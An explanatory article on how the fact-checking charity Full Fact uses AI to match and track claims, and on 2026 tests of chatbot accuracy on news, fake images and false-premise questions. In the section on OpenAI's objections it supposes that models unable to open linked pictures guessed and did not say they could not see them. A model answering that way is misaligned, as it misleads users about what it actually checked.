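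Full Fact's *The AI Election* (2024) describes the live transcription as flagging "incorrect statements". This is generous, because the software can recognise a statement as incorrect only if a person has already checked it. Among new claims, it can only highlight those that may be worth checking. News Machines reported that it did this for local journalists during a five-hour Liberian presidential debate on Facebook.

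### From an alert to a correction

After an alert, a fact checker reads the sentence in context and decides whether to ask for a correction. Full Fact prioritises claims that are of public interest, could cause harm and are likely to spread further, according to its *After we fact check*.

Full Fact says its software once found several MPs repeating a misleading claim about migrant numbers, so staff could ask them to correct it. The charity doesn't identify the claim, but it was probably the Conservative claim that Labour would let in 100,000 extra migrants a year under a quota deal with the EU. Labour said it had no plans to join such a deal, and the figure was unreliable.

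Full Fact wrote to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and to the Conservative party chair, asking them to stop party members from repeating the claim. Neither had replied by the time Sunak used a similar figure at Prime Minister's Questions, according to Full Fact's *Maria Caulfield latest MP to repeat misleading claim about Labour’s immigration plans*. Caulfield, a health minister, put the number at 120,000, which again shows why a matcher can't require identical figures.

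The software detected 25 repeats of the 100,000 claim. One was in a *Daily Express* article by Richard Holden, who later became a party chair. Neither he nor the newspaper agreed to correct it, so Full Fact complained to IPSO, a press regulator funded by publishers. IPSO ruled that the article was significantly inaccurate, and the newspaper corrected it more than nine months after publication. According to Full Fact, it was the only one of the 25 repeats that anyone had corrected by then.

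Full Fact had more success with the claim about 24,000 deportations. The figure covered everyone the government counted as returned, most of whom had left voluntarily. The software detected MacAlister's post of 28 April 2025, Full Fact contacted him, and he edited it the next day. Taylor took three days to correct his, and two more Labour MPs soon corrected theirs. John Healey, the defence secretary, had made the same claim on the radio but didn't correct it, according to Full Fact's *Corrections secured, but more needed* (2025). Full Fact added him to its public list of MPs who have ignored repeated requests. In such cases the charity now also attaches its fact check to the original social media post or alerts the broadcaster.

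## Why the software does not decide what is true

Before Full Fact asks an MP to correct a post, a person has to establish that the post is wrong. The charity's software may use a generative model to identify who is claiming what in an article, or whether two claims mean the same thing. Full Fact says it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because "no model, generative or conventional, can reliably answer that".

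A fact checker finds the source of any statistics, offers whoever made the claim a chance to reply where appropriate, and writes the article. At least two senior colleagues then review it, according to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*. For other material, staff may use AI for research if they verify the results fully, and at least one person must review any content that AI helped to produce.

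### Hallucination, bias and reasoning

Full Fact keeps people in charge partly because of hallucination and bias. A model hallucinates when it makes up something plausible, such as a report that doesn't exist. Human review is a good defence against this, because a fact checker who looks for the report won't find it. Bias is harder to notice, since every sentence in an answer can be accurate while the choice of sources favours one side. People are biased too, so it's a good idea to have several of them review each article.

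The charity's main reason is that even the most advanced AI "does not come close to human reasoning". It also says that judging truth takes knowledge of the world. For example, a model can detect from the words alone whether another MP has repeated Boris Johnson's claim about employment. To judge whether the claim is true, it would need the latest figures and the information that the payroll count leaves out the self-employed.

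Lucas Graves, who studies fact checking, took a similar view in a 2018 factsheet for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. He wrote that much of fact checking needs judgement and a sense of context that software was far from having, and he saw more promise in tools that assist fact checkers. Babakar and Moy had made a much more optimistic forecast two years earlier.

### The Stats Checker

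Full Fact has nonetheless tried to automate part of the judgement. The Stats Checker, like the 2016 prototype called Stats, was meant to compare statistical claims with official figures. To check a claim such as "unemployment has fallen since 2019", a program has to identify the measure, place and period the speaker means and then find the matching data, both of which are harder than comparing the numbers.

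Choosing the wrong data can reverse the result. A program that compared Johnson's claim with the payroll figures would rate it correct, but one that used figures including the self-employed would rate it false.

After the claim-matching exercise of 2021, Full Fact asked thousands of supporters to help train the Stats Checker. The charity used an idea from coin tossing to make the training more efficient, presumably to decide when enough people had judged an example. It did not mention the Stats Checker in its 2025 account of its tools, so the Stats Checker probably never became part of the regular software.

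Researchers at the time did consider using software to reach verdicts. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021), a survey that David Corney of Full Fact co-wrote, covers technology for verifying claims as well as for finding and matching them.

### The Government Tracker

After the 2024 election, Full Fact wanted to track about 300 pledges from Labour's manifesto throughout the parliament. Other organisations that had tried this warned that it took too much time to sustain. Full Fact worked with researchers at Cambridge University on a system, described in JournalismAI's *Full Fact*, that uses two generative models.

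Gemini drafts questions that help fact checkers explain each pledge. Corney says it is good at capturing how most people would understand a term such as "inflation", something experts can forget. ChatGPT then searches trusted sources for news about the pledge and uses the first results to write more specific searches. This can find a ministerial announcement that affects a pledge without mentioning it. The system summarises what it finds in bullet points with links to the sources.

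Fact checkers review all of this before publication and judge how far the government has got. They soon found that the system was poor at identifying relevant information. For example, it treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as progress on a national education pledge.

The team raised the system's accuracy from 50% to 80%. JournalismAI dates this to July 2024, probably by mistake, since Labour took office only that month, and it doesn't define accuracy. If one pledge in five had an error, an unreviewed update of all 300 would contain errors in about 60 pledges, so Full Fact has good reason to insist on review. Still, the tracker does much more than check whether two sentences match, and it determines which evidence the fact checkers see first.

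### Full Fact's tests of chatbots

Full Fact won't ask its own software whether a claim is true, but in February 2026 it began testing how chatbots would answer that question. Just before publishing a fact check, reporters asked several models a neutrally worded question about the claim, and they asked it again after publication. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

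In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Many cases involve more than one model, so the table's columns add up to more than 39.

| Model | Cases before the fact check | Cases after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

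Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts. Nine errors would be a poor result for ChatGPT out of 50 questions but a fairly good one out of 500.

Pictures and video account for 27 of the 33 earlier cases. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window as real. Some errors involved text. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor, but added that the King had intervened in the city's affairs, citing fake news articles as evidence.

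Publishing a fact check often improved the models' answers. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave correct answers afterwards. After Full Fact checked another story, Grok's output no longer included a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but it then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested the models through an API, a connection for developers that differs from the ChatGPT consumers use. It also said that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. The second objection is serious because many of the errors concerned pictures. A model that couldn't open a link may have been guessing, although it should have reported that it couldn't access the picture.

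Google also criticised the use of a developer channel and called the Gemini models out of date. The second criticism is fair for the two 2.5 models, but Full Fact describes Gemini 3 as Google's latest generation at the time, and 3.1 Pro appears in seven of the earlier cases. Google added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had already published its fact checks, which Gemini could have found online, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered before anyone had checked the claims. X didn't reply to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

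### The first benchmark report

The benchmark Full Fact is building with the McGovern grant is more systematic. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked five leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. That comes to about 1,540 answers from each chatbot. The five were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, because TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article on a chatbot test from the same week, lists them.

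The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on five criteria:

- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency from day to day and between different wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on questions that matter for democracy

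Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. Most of the errors were less striking than those in the August list. Some chatbots gave old figures or policies as current, several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

This benchmark is better evidence about the information people get from chatbots than about whether a model could do Full Fact's job. Official sources presumably answer most of these questions, whereas a fact checker may be the first person to investigate a claim. Asking a question 70 times measures consistency well, but 22 questions are too few to represent everything people ask.

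### High scores and false premises

Outside researchers have found that chatbots can be very accurate about recent news. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026. Each day they wrote multiple-choice questions in six languages from that day's BBC stories, 2,100 questions in all. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with 95.6% correct, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0%).

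Multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day test, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points on average. Even so, the results are good for stories that were only hours old.

The scores fell sharply when the questions contained a false premise. In one BBC story, the Center for Progressive Reform said that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. A chatbot that answers 53% gives the correct number but accepts the false premise that it came from the Heritage Foundation.

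Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions each answered 100 altered questions. The table combines results from Suzgun and colleagues with those in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
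| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 scored hardly better than the 17% or so expected from random guessing. Grok often found the right facts but did not detect that the question was wrong. Claude often detected the problem but still chose a wrong answer.

These questions are closer to a fact checker's work than the ordinary ones are, because fact checkers mostly deal with claims they suspect are false. But the questions are also harsher than necessary, because a fact checker could ask whether the Heritage Foundation had published a figure at all, instead of assuming that it had.

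Other tests of chatbots from 2026 had very different results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, though it used only ten claims. In August, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

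Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. This conflicts less with the BBC results than it seems to, because a long answer may contain a dozen facts, any of which can be wrong, while a multiple-choice answer contains one. On finance, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes errors as small as a share price off by a few dollars.

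### What curated evidence adds

A model can do much better with good evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on more than 6,000 claims. The test used PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

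Without help, standard models had an F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. The scores are low partly because the ratings are so fine-grained. A model that calls a claim "mostly true" when PolitiFact chose "half true" is marked wrong, though two people might also disagree about it. Models built for step-by-step reasoning gained just 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.50 but didn't help Google's models, which rarely cited sources.

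The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, a program used embeddings to find the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt. The right summary was among the first three 96% of the time. With nine summaries, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.90.

But each summary also contained PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could get the right answer by finding the relevant summary and copying the rating. That is closer to Full Fact's claim matching than to independent fact checking. The result is still useful because it means software can reliably pass on a verdict once a person has reached it, but we can infer little from it about what a model would do with the same evidence and no verdict.

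The study also gives some support to Full Fact's concern about bias. The sources that OpenAI's search models cited were mostly credible but leaned left, even when DeVerna and colleagues left out PolitiFact. They couldn't tell whether the models, the search systems or the available sources caused the lean.

### Does the 2025 statement still hold?

Full Fact's statement that no model can reliably judge truth is too broad as of late 2026. Chatbots with web search can answer many factual questions about the news correctly, and newer models have replaced most of the ones tested in these studies. The statement is more accurate for new claims, fake pictures and questions based on a false premise.

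The charity mainly justifies the rule by pointing to a gap in human-like reasoning, which no longer looks like the best reason for it. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of errors to models finding the wrong source or no useful source. When a model found the right source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. DeVerna and colleagues likewise concluded that access to the right information mattered more than reasoning. Neither study settles the matter, since picking a detail out of a news story takes less reasoning than weighing two conflicting official figures.

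A better reason is the harm that wrong verdicts can do. Software with 95.6% accuracy, the best score in the BBC test, would have got nine or ten of Full Fact's roughly 217 verdicts from the 2024 election campaign wrong, and the charity would have asked people to correct true statements. Fact checkers make mistakes too, but none of these studies measured how often. Suzgun and colleagues wanted a human comparison but found it impractical to run one in real time.

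Full Fact is well placed to show how often a current model agrees with its finished fact checks, because its reporters already collect models' answers before each one comes out. The charity could publish every question with the models' answers, both right and wrong. An outside panel could then judge the disagreements, in case the model was sometimes right.

### What human review can't repair

Reviewers can only judge what reaches them. They can reject a bad match or a claim that isn't worth checking, but they won't notice a claim that the software ranked too low or a repeat that it failed to match. The software processes a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. If one in 10,000 of those contained an important false claim that the software left off the list, staff would miss about 33 such claims a day, even if they judged every item they reviewed correctly.

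Other claims never enter the software. For example, Full Fact doesn't list private messaging groups among the sources it monitors. The matcher also uses only recent fact checks, so a falsehood that returns after several years may raise no alert even though its fact check is still online.

The Government Tracker has the same weakness. Reviewers can follow a link and find that a bullet point is wrong, but they can't see an announcement that the search missed. Better software could also make them less careful. Suzgun and colleagues argue that people are more inclined to rely on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30% of the time.

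The software also covers few languages. Full Fact lists English, French and Arabic, but many of the countries where fact checkers have used the tools have other widely spoken languages, which fact checkers have to monitor without the software. A newsroom that relies on the morning list could end up checking mostly what people say in the three listed languages.

Adding a language doesn't guarantee equal quality. In the BBC test, all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, against 89–91% in the other five languages. Arabic scores were close to those in English. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English sources that gave different details. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, from an English-language website, but the figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%.

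These results are for chatbots, which do a different job from Full Fact's tools, but they are a good reason to measure accuracy separately in each language. Full Fact could have local fact checkers read a random sample of the sentences its software left out, though this would use some of the time the software saves.
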